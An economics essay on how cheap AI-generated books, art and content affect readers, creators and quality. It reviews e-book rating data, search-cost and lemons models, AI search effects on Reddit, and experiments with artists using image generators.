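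The number of ratings a book gets is a rough guide to its sales. For e-books from 2017 to 2020, the correlation between the two (1 is a perfect match) was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. Benzell and Fradkin objected that online shops keep changing how they ask for ratings, so the number of ratings per sale can change even when sales don't. Reimers and Waldfogel partly answered this objection by repeating their main comparison with Amazon's sales ranks, which don't depend on whether buyers leave ratings. AI books did worse on sales rank too.

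### Worse on average, better in the middle

After 2022, the typical new book received fewer ratings, and the drop was largest in the categories that grew fastest. A 10% increase in a category's monthly releases was associated with about 6% fewer ratings for its typical book. Books at a given percentile of their category, such as the top 5% mark, also did worse.

Among books ranked below 600th in their category and month, a 10% increase in releases went with about 12% more ratings at the same rank. There was no detectable change among the top 200, which made up nearly 6% of the roughly 3,600 new titles released each month in an average category in 2022.

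It is hard to be sure that better books caused the improvement at lower ranks. If more people start reading travel guides, the 800th travel guide gets more ratings and more people write travel guides, even if no guide gets any better. Benzell and Fradkin considered this a serious problem with the early version and wanted an AI detector run on the leading books before giving AI any credit. The revised paper reports detector results, but for a random sample of books, not specifically the leading ones.

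The detector's results are consistent with AI works adding to human ones. The number of human books and their spread of ratings stayed about the same from 2022 to 2025, while AI books accumulated at the bottom and then spread upwards. No AI books were at the highest levels of use in 2023, but a few had reached them by 2025. The study's newest books came out in December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

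AI books averaged about six ratings each and human books about 82. Much of that difference arises because the AI books are newer and fall in different categories. After adjustment for age, AI books had 61% fewer ratings than human books of the same category and month. They were also cheaper, averaging about $8 compared with $16, so some readers may have bought them for the price.

AI books also had lower star ratings, by about 0.2 of a star in the same kind of comparison, so customers get some warning. But a good rating does not prove that readers are happy with an AI book. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. The book that reviewers most often suspected of being AI-generated averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

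### Who uses AI

AI books could be less popular because AI makes books worse or because less popular authors use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 e-books that came out between 2008 and 2025 in eight smaller categories, such as economics, world history and mysteries with women sleuths. They ran the detector on about 9,000 of the recent books, leaving out authors with more than ten books.

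Authors who published their first book after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for authors who had published before. Among the established authors, those whose earlier books had few ratings were most likely to use it.

In this sample, AI books had 89% fewer ratings than other books in 2023. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 35%. An author's AI books really do seem to be less popular than her other books, but most of the overall gap comes from who chooses to use AI. (Using AI may also go with other things, such as spending less time on the book, which this comparison can't separate from the effect of the software.)

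Both gaps shrank over time. By 2025, AI books had 78% fewer ratings than other books overall and 29% fewer than other books by the same author. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the change within authors to better technology, because authors who had already published several AI books did not do significantly better with the next one. The evidence is thin, because the within-author gap's fall from 35% to 29% is well within the margin of error. Once they control for how many AI books an author has already published, the gap is also about as large in 2025 as in 2023. The overall gap narrowed much more clearly, probably mostly because better authors took up AI.

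The same data show no sign that established authors are giving up. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for how output usually changes over a writing career. These authors' output was steady until the middle of 2023 and rose above its earlier level from 2024 on. Some of them use AI, which may partly explain the increase. A listener to Benzell and Fradkin's podcast suggested another reason: AI helps authors finish books they had already planned, in which case some of today's extra titles would otherwise have come out later. Book counts don't measure what authors earn.

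### What the extra books are worth to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the value of AI books to readers with a *nested logit* model, which works backwards from what people choose to how much they like it. Each person either picks one of the year's new books or picks none of them. How much she likes a book is

liking = *δ* + *ζ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *ε*

where *δ* (delta) is the book's general appeal, *ζ* (zeta) is how much she likes new books as a group, and *ε* (epsilon) is her personal taste for this one. The number *ρ* (rho) is between 0 and 1 and measures how alike the books are to readers. (Reimers and Waldfogel call it sigma, which has another meaning in the Dixit-Stiglitz model.) If *ρ* is close to 1, personal taste for particular books hardly matters, and a new book mostly takes readers from other new books. If it is close to 0, a new book mostly attracts people who would otherwise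 not have read any of them.

The share of people who pick a book reveals its *δ*. The consumer surplus from a set of books is then proportional to

ln(1 + *D*^(1 − *ρ*))

where *D* is the sum of e^(*δ*/(1 − *ρ*)) over all the books in the set. Reimers and Waldfogel worked this out for all of a year's new books, using ratings in place of sales, and then again without the AI books. The difference is the gain from AI.

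The calculation comes down to two numbers. Each book's contribution to *D* is proportional to its share of the ratings, and new books are only a small part of the market as Reimers and Waldfogel define it. So if AI books get a share *a* of all the ratings, the gain is very nearly

gain = 1 / (1 − *a*)^(1 − *ρ*) − 1

Reimers and Waldfogel set *ρ* at 0.443, a value from their earlier research. At that value, their estimated gain of 7.23% for 2025 implies that AI books got about 12% of the ratings. The table gives their results for each year and for two other values of *ρ*, along with the share of ratings that the formula implies.

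| Year | AI share of new books | Implied AI share of ratings | Gain if *ρ* = 0.443 | Gain if *ρ* = 0.25 | Gain if *ρ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 0.8% | 0.44% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| 2024 | 34% | 5.6% | 3.26% | 4.38% | 1.45% |
| 2025 | 53% | 12% | 7.23% | 9.82% | 3.19% |

More than half of the new books of 2025 got about an eighth of the ratings and raised readers' surplus by about 7%. Earlier estimates, which the NBER published in May 2026, compared books from 2020–22 with books from 2023–25. By those estimates, the drop in average quality would have cut the surplus by 13% if the number of books had not grown. Because the number did grow, the surplus rose by about 5%, and it would rise by about 10% at the peak rate of release.

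The gain depends heavily on *ρ*. A value of 0.443 means that if AI books disappeared, a little over half of their readers would not read any of that year's other new books, and the rest would switch to one, which is the business stealing discussed earlier. That value comes from a study published before AI books existed. If somebody republished every new novel under a second title and readers split evenly between the two, readers would gain nothing, but the formula would show a gain of 47%. AI books aren't copies, but if they resemble existing books more than those resemble one another, the right *ρ* is higher and the gain smaller. Someone who reads a romance every week and picks an AI one this time may well have picked a human one otherwise.

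Two other choices probably make the gain look larger than it is. The comparison assumes that none of the AI books would have existed without AI, but some of their authors were publishing before 2023 and might have written a book anyway, perhaps a more popular one. The percentages also cover only each year's new books, and the gain would be smaller if measured against all the books readers can choose from, including older ones. Aguiar and Waldfogel included older songs in their calculation, which is one reason their dollar figures were so low.

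The model also leaves out the effort of searching, because it assumes that a reader knows how much she would like each of the three million new books of 2025 and picks her favourite. Every extra book, however bad, adds something to *D*, so in this model no number of bad books can make readers worse off. A post on the blog Conversable Economist accepts that there has been a modest gain, but only if people can ignore the low-quality books with little effort.

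## What happens when there is too much to look through

A reader can't know how much she would like a new novel until she has spent some time on it, and about three million e-books came out in 2025. The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He argued that information uses up attention as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

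Simon also pointed out that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including their reading time. A novel that costs $5.32 to generate takes nearly seven hours to read, or $100 of a reader's time at $15 an hour. Those hours aren't wasted if she enjoys the novel, but she does lose the time she spends on the descriptions and opening pages of books she rejects, and a large increase in cheap books could add to that loss.

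### When to stop looking

Economists model a search as a series of decisions. After each book, the reader compares the time and effort of looking at another with what she can expect to gain from it.

Suppose every novel in an online shop costs $2, and each is worth between nothing and $10 to a particular reader, with every amount equally likely. To find out what a novel is worth to her, she has to read its description and a few pages, which takes effort she values at 20 cents. If the best novel so far is worth $6 to her, the next has a 40% chance of beating it, by $2 on average. Another look is therefore worth 80 cents, more than the effort, so she should take it. If the best so far is worth $9, the next has a 10% chance of beating it, by 50 cents on average. Another look is then worth only five cents, so she should stop. At $8, another look is worth exactly the 20 cents of effort, because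 she has a 20% chance of gaining $1 on average. She therefore buys the first novel worth at least $8 to her, which takes five looks on average.

*Firm pricing with consumer search* (Anderson and Renault, 2016), a survey of search models, shows that a reader's rule for when to stop looking is the same however many novels remain. If looking at one more novel isn't worth the effort, a longer search isn't either, because finding a better book would leave her less to gain from the next look.

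This means that more novels of the same kind do her no harm. She looks at about five whether the shop stocks a thousand or a million. What can harm her is a fall in the share of novels that are any use to her. Call that share *γ* (gamma), and suppose that she can tell after one look that the others are worthless. Each look now pays off less often, so she stops at the value *u* where

*γ* × (10 − *u*)² / 20 = 0.20

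If *γ* is 1, *u* is $8, as before. If *γ* is 0.25, *u* is $6.

*True Monopolistic Competition as a Result of Imperfect Information* (Wolinsky, 1986) models how sellers set prices when many of them offer different products and buyers have to look at each one to judge it. Each seller then competes only with the buyer's option of looking further. In the example, the readers who buy a given novel for $2 value it at anything from $8 to $10. If its seller raises the price by one cent, the one buyer in 200 who values it at less than $8.01 will look elsewhere. The seller loses 0.5% of sales and earns 0.5% more on the rest, so with free copying there is no reason to change the price. When good novels are rarer, looking further is less attractive and sellers can charge more.

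| Share of novels that suit her | Least value she settles for | Novels she looks at | Price | Her gain after price and looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.00 | 5 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| 50% | $7.17 | 7 | $2.83 | $4.34 |
| 25% | $6.00 | 10 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 16% | $5.00 | 12.5 | $5.00 | $0.00 |

If fewer than 16% of the novels suit her, she expects to lose by looking at all, and the market disappears. Real readers differ in how much they mind looking, so they would drop out gradually. Online shops also show prices next to the covers, which makes prices easier to compare, so they probably rise less than in the table. On a site where everything is free, the reader in the example would still look as long as at least 4% of the novels suited her.

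Monthly e-book releases have tripled. If none of the extra books suited this reader and she browsed at random, the share of books that suited her would fall to a third of its earlier level. If all the books had suited her before the increase, her gain would fall from $6 to about $3. If only 25% had, she would stop looking. The same increase therefore does much more harm in a market where readers already had to reject most of what they saw.

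Readers look at a second novel only because it may differ from the first. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that if products are identical, even a tiny search cost lets every seller charge as much as a monopolist, because nobody bothers to compare. Prices in a genre full of interchangeable novels could move in that direction. Anderson and Renault (1999), in *Pricing, product diversity, and search costs*, found that a higher search cost increases the number of products on the market but lowers the number that would be best overall. Sellers can charge more, which attracts new sellers, but buyers look at fewer products and so benefit less from the extra choice. The excess is largest when people care little about variety and search costs are high.

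### Cheap entry and weaker sellers

In these models, the share of good products is simply given. Chen and Zhang (2016), in *Entry and Welfare in Search Markets*, let it depend on the cost of entering the market. Each potential seller knows how likely his product is to suit a buyer, and he enters if he expects to earn back the entry cost. When that cost falls, the newcomers are the sellers whose prospects were too poor before. Buyers get more sellers to look at, but a typical look is less likely to succeed. Chen and Zhang combine the two effects in a formula:

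buyers' gain = chance of finding a suitable product × (value of finding one − *s* / *γ*)

Here *s* is the cost of one look and *γ* is the share of looks that turn up a suitable product. Finding one takes 1/*γ* looks on average, so the average cost is *s*/*γ*.

In one worked example, there are three potential sellers, each look costs a buyer 0.05, and a suitable product is worth 0.125 more to her than its price. If entry is free, all three sellers enter and half of all looks succeed. The buyer then has an 87.5% chance of finding something suitable, but looking costs her an average of 0.10 per suitable product found, so her expected gain is 0.022. If entry costs 0.083, only sellers whose products suit at least about half of buyers enter. Her chance of finding something suitable falls to 76%, but the average cost of looking per suitable product found falls to 0.067, and her expected gain doubles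 to 0.044.

Lowering the cost of entry helps buyers down to a certain point, and lowering it further hurts them. This point is higher when searching is harder or when more people could become sellers. AI has greatly increased the number of people who could publish a novel, so by this reasoning the best entry cost for readers has risen, while the actual cost has fallen sharply.

Free entry is good for sellers, though. In the example, buyers and sellers together gain 0.241 when entry is free and 0.108 when it costs 0.083. Chen and Zhang note that the harm to buyers disappears if they can tell which sellers are good and look at those first, and is negligible when looking takes almost no effort.

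Their mechanism also depends on sellers knowing how good their products are. If nobody can predict which novels readers will like, lower costs bring in more novels, but not worse ones on average. The evidence on e-books suggests that success is partly predictable, since less popular authors were more likely to use AI, but some AI books still found many readers.

### A glance at every print

The 10,000 buyers on the colour wheel knew every print without looking. Now suppose that each buyer has to glance at every listing, and that a glance costs a tenth of a cent, which is about a quarter of a second of her time at $15 an hour. (This extension of Salop's model is an illustration worked out here, not a published result.)

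One more listing takes a tenth of a cent from each of 10,000 people, so it costs buyers $10 in total, whatever it cost to create. Economists call this kind of harm *congestion*, because each extra product makes all the others harder to find. The market still offers 200/√*F* prints, where *F* is the creation cost. Creation and disappointment together still cost 250√*F*, so the total is

total cost = 250√*F* + 2,000 / √*F*

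| Creation cost per print | Prints on sale | Creation and disappointment | Glancing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 10 | $5,000 | $100 | $5,100 |
| $8 | 71 | $707 | $707 | $1,414 |
| $4 | 100 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $0.04 | 1,000 | $50 | $10,000 | $10,050 |

Cheaper creation greatly reduces the total cost to society until a print costs $8 to create. Below that, the total rises again, and at four cents it is about twice what it was at $400. Waste shrank as creation got cheaper in the case without glancing, but this no longer holds once buyers have to glance at prints. Each print then takes $10 of attention, so the best number of prints never exceeds 32, even if they cost nothing to create. At four cents, the market has 1,000 prints when it should have 32, and nearly all of the $10,050 total is waste.

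A buyer doesn't have to look at every print. She can glance at them in random order and stop when one is close enough to her favourite colour. A random print has a 2*d* chance of lying within a distance *d* of her favourite on either side, where *d* is a fraction of the wheel. If it does, it is worth $4 × *d*/2 more to her, on average, than a print at distance *d*. The gain from one more glance is therefore 4*d*². A glance costs her a tenth of a cent, so she stops once she finds a print within about 1/63 of the wheel. She looks at about 32 prints, which costs her 3.2 cents, and loses another 3.2 cents in value because the print she picks isn't exactly her favourite colour. Sellers can charge 6.3 cents, so her total cost is 12.6 cents, or about $1,265 for all 10,000 buyers.

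That total doesn't depend on the creation cost, as long as there are plenty of prints. At four cents, the market has nearly 16,000 prints, most buyers never see most of them, and nobody is better or worse off than at $4. This holds if the extra prints are as good as the old ones. If 99 in every 100 are smudged and useless, buyers have to look much longer and settle for less, and the total is ten times as high, at about $12,650.

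She does far better with a search tool. If she can name her favourite colour and the tool shows her the ten nearest prints, she spends one cent on glancing at them, however many prints exist.

| How buyers find a print | Total cost when a print costs $4 to create | Total cost when it costs four cents |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at every print | $1,500 | $10,050 |
| Look at random prints and stop at a good one | $1,265 | $1,265 |
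| See the ten nearest prints | $600 | $150 |

So the same fall in creation cost can be very harmful, make no difference or be very helpful, depending on how buyers find prints. Filtering by colour is easy because a buyer can name the colour she wants and a computer can measure it. A funny, melancholy novel is harder for a reader to describe, and the seller of an unfunny one can use the same words.

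Filters have costs too, but society may pay them only once. If a reviewer spends $1 on each of 1,000 prints, the total is $1,000, a tenth of what the buyers would spend glancing at them all. But buyers save little unless the reviewer rejects most of the prints. If he passes 950, each buyer still spends 95 cents looking. Simon made the same point about computers and new departments in organisations, which save other people's attention only if they take in more information than they put out.

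### When effort stops proving anything

So far, buyers could learn all they needed to know about a product by looking at it. Often they can't, and then sellers of good products can suffer too. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars describes the extreme case. Sellers know whether their cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers can't tell and offer a price based on the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who withdraw them. The average car then gets worse, buyers offer less, and the market may collapse.

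The same thing could happen to novels. Suppose a good novel is worth $10 to a reader, and its author needs $6 a copy to make writing it worthwhile. A poor one is worth $1 and costs next to nothing to generate. If readers can't tell them apart and 60% are good, a novel is worth $6.40 on average, which is just enough for careful authors to keep writing. If the share falls to 50%, the average drops to $5.50 and careful authors stop. Only poor novels are left, although readers would gladly have paid for good ones. Careful authors stop once the share of good novels falls below about 56%, so a fairly small increase in poor novels can be enough to drive out the good ones.

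Writing a book used to take so much effort that readers had some protection from bad ones. An author who suspected that nobody would like her book had little reason to spend 300 days on it, so a long, grammatical manuscript with a decent cover suggested that somebody believed in it. Economists call such a clue a *signal*, and it works only if the seller of a poor product would lose more by sending it than he would gain. An author who expects to sell 50 copies at $2 won't write for a year to earn $100, but he may well spend $5.32 to earn it. Once poor books can have the same length, grammar and cover as good ones, readers can learn very little from those features.

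Zhang and Zhang (2025) model this change in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*. They assume that AI can replace people in making poor content but only assists them in making good content, so cheaper AI lowers the cost of poor content more. As more poor content appears, the clues that people rely on become less accurate, and society is worse off. People who check something also make the clues more accurate for everybody else, but nobody pays them for that benefit, so they check too little.

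The model's main result depends heavily on that assumption about what AI can do. An experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because trained readers preferred excerpts written by a fine-tuned AI model. If AI also makes good novels much cheaper to produce, more of the new novels will be good, but readers will still have to work out which ones are.

Some readers now consider whether AI wrote a book when they judge it. In Dibia's sample of critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, an AI model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%, as suggesting that AI had written the book, though two of them turned out on closer reading to say nothing about AI. Suspicion was much more common among books about generative AI, at 13 of 37 reviews, all for three titles. Gardening was next, with eight of 141, followed by computer security, with six of 111.

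Some reviewers had good evidence, such as one who wrote that a herb guide's author didn't exist and that its photos showed the wrong plants. But seven of the 36 genuine accusations gave no evidence, and two concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. "AI-generated" has partly become a way of calling a book dull. Style is also a poor guide. Dibia cites experiments in which people correctly identified AI-written self-descriptions only 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. People who use language models every day for writing do much better, at least with non-fiction.

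In Akerlof's market, this uncertainty would make readers unwilling to pay for any book. Dibia found no sign of that. The suspected books had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book whose sales had been ruined by suspicion. The reviews were also the most prominent critical ones, half of them with a single star, so they don't show how many ordinary readers have doubts.

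Established authors have a reputation to protect and earlier books that readers can check. Beginners have neither, so if suspicion does spread, it will probably hurt unknown human writers first.

Mathematics has a much better way to deal with doubt, because a computer can check a proof. About 45% of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, with solutions or progress on hundreds of problems, came with proof code that can be checked this way, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a program. If the program passes the check, every step follows from the ones before, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author or judge the proof by its style. She still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether the theorem interests her, but both take far less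 time than checking a long proof line by line.

Software can find spelling mistakes in a novel, or dead characters who reappear, but it can't check whether the novel is funny or moving, because that depends on the reader. Cheap creation therefore strains attention much less where a computer can recognise a good result than where each person has to judge for herself.

### AI that makes looking cheaper

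AI can also help people look, for example by reading a thousand book descriptions and suggesting five based on what a reader enjoyed last year. In the novel example, the reader's gain depends only on the cost of a look divided by the share of novels that suit her. If that share falls from 100% to 25% but the cost of a look falls from 20 cents to five, she is as well off as before. She still looks until she finds a novel worth at least $8, which now takes 20 looks on average instead of five but still costs $1. She gains from AI if the cost of a look falls proportionally more than the share of novels that suit her, and loses if it falls less.

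A study of Google and the discussion site Reddit provides some evidence that AI can bring obscure content to light. Reddit users post and comment in communities on particular topics. Since 2024, Google has shown many users an *AI Overview*, a short AI-written answer with links to its sources, above the usual search results. Google's rules exclude adult communities from these overviews but not from ordinary results. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this rule as a natural experiment in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. They compared 70,683 ordinary communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, before and after Google expanded the overviews to six more countries in August 2024.

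Ordinary communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, an increase of 12.0% on their earlier average. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the increase came mostly from new commenters rather than from regulars writing more. Smaller communities gained most in proportion to their size:

| Subscribers | Extra comments a day | Increase in comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 238 | 0.7 | 49% |
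| 239 to 2,080 | 6.1 | 56% |
| 2,081 to 12,385 | 11.1 | 36% |
| More than 12,385 | 35.3 | 10% |

Most of the extra comments still went to the largest communities, but activity rose by half in a small community that would have been hard to find through a ranked list of links. A good filter should similarly help the beekeeping mystery reach its 300 scattered readers.

More than a quarter of the measured effect, though, comes from the decline of the adult communities, which lost about 3.4 comments a day on average while ordinary ones gained about 9.2. If the adult communities declined for a reason specific to them, the estimate is too high. Zhang and colleagues found no similar gap opening around three earlier events that might have caused one, including Reddit's licensing deal with Google. Comment counts also don't show whether people found what they were looking for.

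The gains were uneven. An AI model sorted the communities into those valued mainly for facts and those valued for discussion, advice and personal experience. The second kind gained 2.3 times as many comments, presumably because a summary can supply a fact but can't replace a long discussion about, say, living in Paris. Zhang and colleagues also cite research that points to losses where a summary is enough. AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia pages by an estimated 15% or so, and a field experiment found that they cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

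The gains on Reddit also shrank when the AI got better at answering. In August 2025, Google extended *AI Mode*, which lets people ask follow-up questions, to most of Reddit's users. The estimated gain fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than five in discussion communities, and from about eight to five in factual ones. The data end in December 2025, so the long-term effect isn't clear. Searchers may be better off because they get answers with less effort, but the people who wrote the original posts get fewer readers and replies. If those writers post less, the AI will have less to draw on.

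Easier search can also do harm when people learn a product's quality only after buying it. *Experience Goods and Consumer Search* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2020) models products whose style buyers can see in advance but whose defects they can't. Sellers can invest in quality and earn a good reputation from early buyers' reviews. As search gets easier, buyers compare more products and prices fall. A good reputation then earns a seller less on each sale, so fewer sellers invest in quality and more products are defective. Under plausible conditions, both buyers and society as a whole are best off when search takes some effort. If buyers could see the defects in advance, they would always gain from easier search, because they could refuse bad products.

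Novels fall between the two cases. A reader can judge the prose from a free preview, but not the plot. An AI assistant that has read the whole book could warn her about a bad ending before she buys it, if it works for her and not for the seller.

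## What happens to quality at the bottom, the middle and the top

Someone who makes creative work for money will make a piece if she expects its revenue to cover the cost of creating it. Suppose a novelist has ideas for six books that she expects to earn $60,000, $20,000, $3,000, $400, $50 and $4. How many she writes depends on what a book costs to create.

| Creation cost per book | Books worth writing | Expected revenue of the weakest | Average expected revenue |
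|---|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $100 | 4 | $400 | $20,850 |
| $5.32 | 5 | $50 | $16,690 |

As creation gets cheaper, she publishes books with poorer prospects and the average falls. Her best book comes out at any of these costs.

Krasowski's *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (2026) applies the same rule to a whole market. In the model, creators know how good their work would be. Most would make something poor and a few something excellent, and they publish if they expect enough readers to cover the cost. Readers choose by quality and personal taste. With one set of values for talent and taste, a 100-fold fall in the creation cost raises the number of works from 1,000 to 100,000. The weakest work and the average work that people read both become 4.6 times worse than before.

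Readers still gain, because in this model, as in the one Reimers and Waldfogel used, finding the best works takes no effort. A fall in the average quality of what people read therefore does not prove harm.

In this argument, the quality of each work is fixed, but cheaper creation may also change how hard people try to improve their work.

### Why the top can stay expensive

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argues that a few firms can dominate an industry, however large the market grows, when spending more in advance makes buyers want a product more. Such spending does little for salt, so a bigger salt market has room for more firms. Soft drink makers can win customers by advertising, so when their market grows, the leaders advertise more and the number of leading firms hardly changes.

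The same logic applies when creation gets cheaper. Suppose buyers spend $16 million a year on puzzle games, and each of *n* equal sellers has $16 million / *n*² left after copying costs. If extra spending doesn't make a game more attractive, sellers enter until that sum just covers the cost of creating a game. Suppose instead that buyers choose the game with the most quality for their money, and that making a game 1% better costs 4.5% more. In a standard version of Sutton's model, the market settles at four sellers.

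| | Sellers and budgets before | Sellers and budgets when every level of quality is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers don't reward quality | 40 sellers, $10,000 each | 400 sellers, $100 each |
| Buyers reward quality | 4 sellers, $1 million each | 4 sellers, $1 million each |

In the second row, a seller who cuts her budget loses more in sales than she saves. Sellers therefore put all the savings from cheaper creation into better games, which end up 2.8 times as good. A newcomer whose game is less than three-quarters as good as the leaders' sells nothing, even if it cost only $5 to make. The leaders' spending depends on how much buyers spend, so the best games can stay expensive to make even when a basic game costs almost nothing.

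That money need not pay human creators. A studio could spend its $1 million on generating and testing thousands of versions of one game.

Sutton's argument holds only if buyers broadly agree about what is better and producers can raise quality by spending more. Blockbuster films and big video games seem to meet both conditions. Prose fits less well, since general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues hardly agreed about which excerpts were better written. Leading publishers may still compete by spending on promotion, which is closer to the advertising in Sutton's examples.

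### A gap above the ceiling

If high-quality content stays expensive to make and low-quality content becomes free, mid-quality content may suffer. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* makes this argument formally. It assumes that AI can make anything up to a fixed quality level at very low cost, but nothing better. A person's best quality depends on her skill, and her cost rises with the square of quality. Each creator either uses AI or does the work herself, whichever earns her more.

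Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, a work of quality *q* earns *q*² dollars, and making it by hand costs half that. AI can make works up to quality 65 for $5 each, so an AI work of quality 65 earns a profit of $4,220.

| Quality of her own best work | Profit from making it herself | Profit from publishing AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,250 | $4,220 |
| 80 | $3,200 | $4,220 |
| 92 | $4,232 | $4,220 |
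| 100 | $5,000 | $4,220 |

Anyone whose best work has a quality between 65 and about 92 does better by publishing AI work, so the market has no work in that range. The paper calls this the "middle-class hollow".

The example holds prices fixed, as the paper's proof does. If thousands of people sell AI work of quality 65, competition should push its price down to almost nothing. A gap still remains, but now because readers who can get quality 65 nearly free will pay only for the difference between that and something better. If they pay $200 in total for each point above 65, a human work of quality 75 earns $2,000 but costs $2,813 to make. Human work covers its cost only at a quality of about 82 or higher.

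The model also includes a cost that cheap AI work imposes on everyone:

buyer's gain = *θ* × quality − price − *β* × ln(1 + *η* × volume of AI work)

*θ* (theta) is how much the buyer cares about quality, *β* (beta) is how much the clutter bothers her, and *η* (eta) sets the scale. The last part is the burden mentioned earlier, which the paper calls information pollution. With the paper's main settings, the arrival of AI raises the share of people who buy anything from 14% to 48% and multiplies total welfare by 3.6. When *β* is larger, welfare rises at first and then falls as the amount of AI work grows.

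The proofs are short sketches, and the one for the welfare result contains a mistake. In it, the buyers who care most about quality leave the market first as pollution grows. By the formula, these buyers gain the most from any given work, so they should leave last, as they do in the paper's appendix. The welfare result is still plausible, since a large enough penalty can outweigh any price cut, but whether it holds depends on the size of *β*, which the paper doesn't measure.

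The pollution term is also the same whatever a buyer chooses, so a reader who only buys new books by an author she has followed for years loses as much as one who browses at random. In this model, pollution can therefore make people stop buying, but it can't make them switch from unknown authors to familiar ones, which seems the more likely reaction.

The paper simulates the transition with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 rounds. Nearly all the human creators disappear between rounds 40 and 60. Their number then recovers to nine, about 18% of the original, and those nine have shifted from technical towards creative skill. But the paper used a search procedure to choose settings at which some humans survive, and it assumed that AI's creative ability improves much more slowly than its technical ability. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether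 human creators will survive or what will save them. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a 72% fall in the average price, but in its own table even the AI work is only 53% cheaper than human work used to be.

Reimers and Waldfogel's e-book data show no gap so far, because AI books spread upwards from the bottom while the number of human books and their ratings held steady. This may be because many authors write for love as well as money, so low profits don't stop them. Another possible reason is that the detector misclassified some of the better AI books as human. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, leading detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from models fine-tuned on an author's books.

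### When another hour adds little

An illustrator working alone improves a picture mostly by spending more hours on it, and AI changes how much each hour achieves. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having artists record themselves at work. In August and September 2024, 219 professional and student artists each made two illustrations based on passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. For the second illustration, 168 randomly chosen artists could use an AI image generator, while the other 51 worked without AI both times. Everyone received 100 yuan, and the best illustrations won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. Expert judges scored the finished pictures and snapshots from every 15 minutes of work, without knowing who had used AI.

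Artists who used AI averaged 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took them an hour without it. But after about an hour with AI, more work brought no detectable improvement. Among those who worked the full 150 minutes, quality with and without AI no longer differed significantly.

Access to AI cut working time by an average of 24 minutes. Without AI, artists most often worked until the time limit, but with it, many stopped after about an hour. Chen and colleagues also found that artists decided when to stop in much the same way with or without AI. They were about three percentage points more likely to stop for every 10-point decrease in what the last 15 minutes of work had added. So, despite the paper's title, the artists seem to have cared about quality as much as before and to have stopped sooner because further work achieved less.

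The paper emphasises that 36% of the artists scored lower with AI than without it, and that most of them had also spent less time. Scores vary from one picture to the next, so about half of the artists would have scored lower the second time if AI had made no difference, which makes the 36% less worrying than it sounds. Average quality rose slightly, though possibly by chance, and there were fewer poor pictures and more good ones.

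AI also made drawing skill matter less. Among artists without AI, the correlation between their scores on the two pictures was 0.43. Among those who used AI for the second picture, it was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

The artists used AI as a tool and did not compete with work made by AI alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether such competition makes people give up. Chen and colleagues expect firms either to aim for the very top or to settle for "good enough", because the quality in between takes many more hours for little visible gain. In their own data, however, the final scores formed a single hump with no gap in the middle. In the theoretical model in *Pandora Box or Golden Fleece* (Gao, Wang and Huang, 2025), AI tools raise the quality of work on a platform but can lower its creativity and price.

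### Quality needs choosy readers

Creators benefit from extra effort only if readers notice it. In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) model a platform that pays creators by the view, whatever the quality. Creators choose between careful and careless work, and readers choose between looking for good work and taking whatever comes. Both sides gradually switch to whichever choice is working better for them.

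One of their simulations can be pictured as 20 writers who each publish one story a week and 100 readers who each have time for ten. Writers earn $1 a view. A careful story costs its writer $2 more than a careless one and is worth $3 more to a reader. A reader can read ten stories at random or spend $2 worth of effort finding the careful ones.

If half the stories are careful, a random reader gets five of them and a choosy one gets ten, so being choosy is worth 5 × $3 = $15. If nearly all the stories are careful, a random choice is almost as good. If hardly any are, there is little to find. Being choosy pays most when there are just enough careful stories to fill a reader's time, and the most it can be worth is

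number of stories × *a* × (1 − *a*) × extra value of a careful story

where *a* is the share of stories that a reader has time for. Here that is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 = $15. If this figure is less than the cost of being choosy, no reader bothers in the long run. Careful stories then get no more views than careless ones, so writers stop making the effort. Chujyo and colleagues call this collapse. Neither the pay per view nor the writer's cost appears in the formula, so paying writers more can't prevent it.

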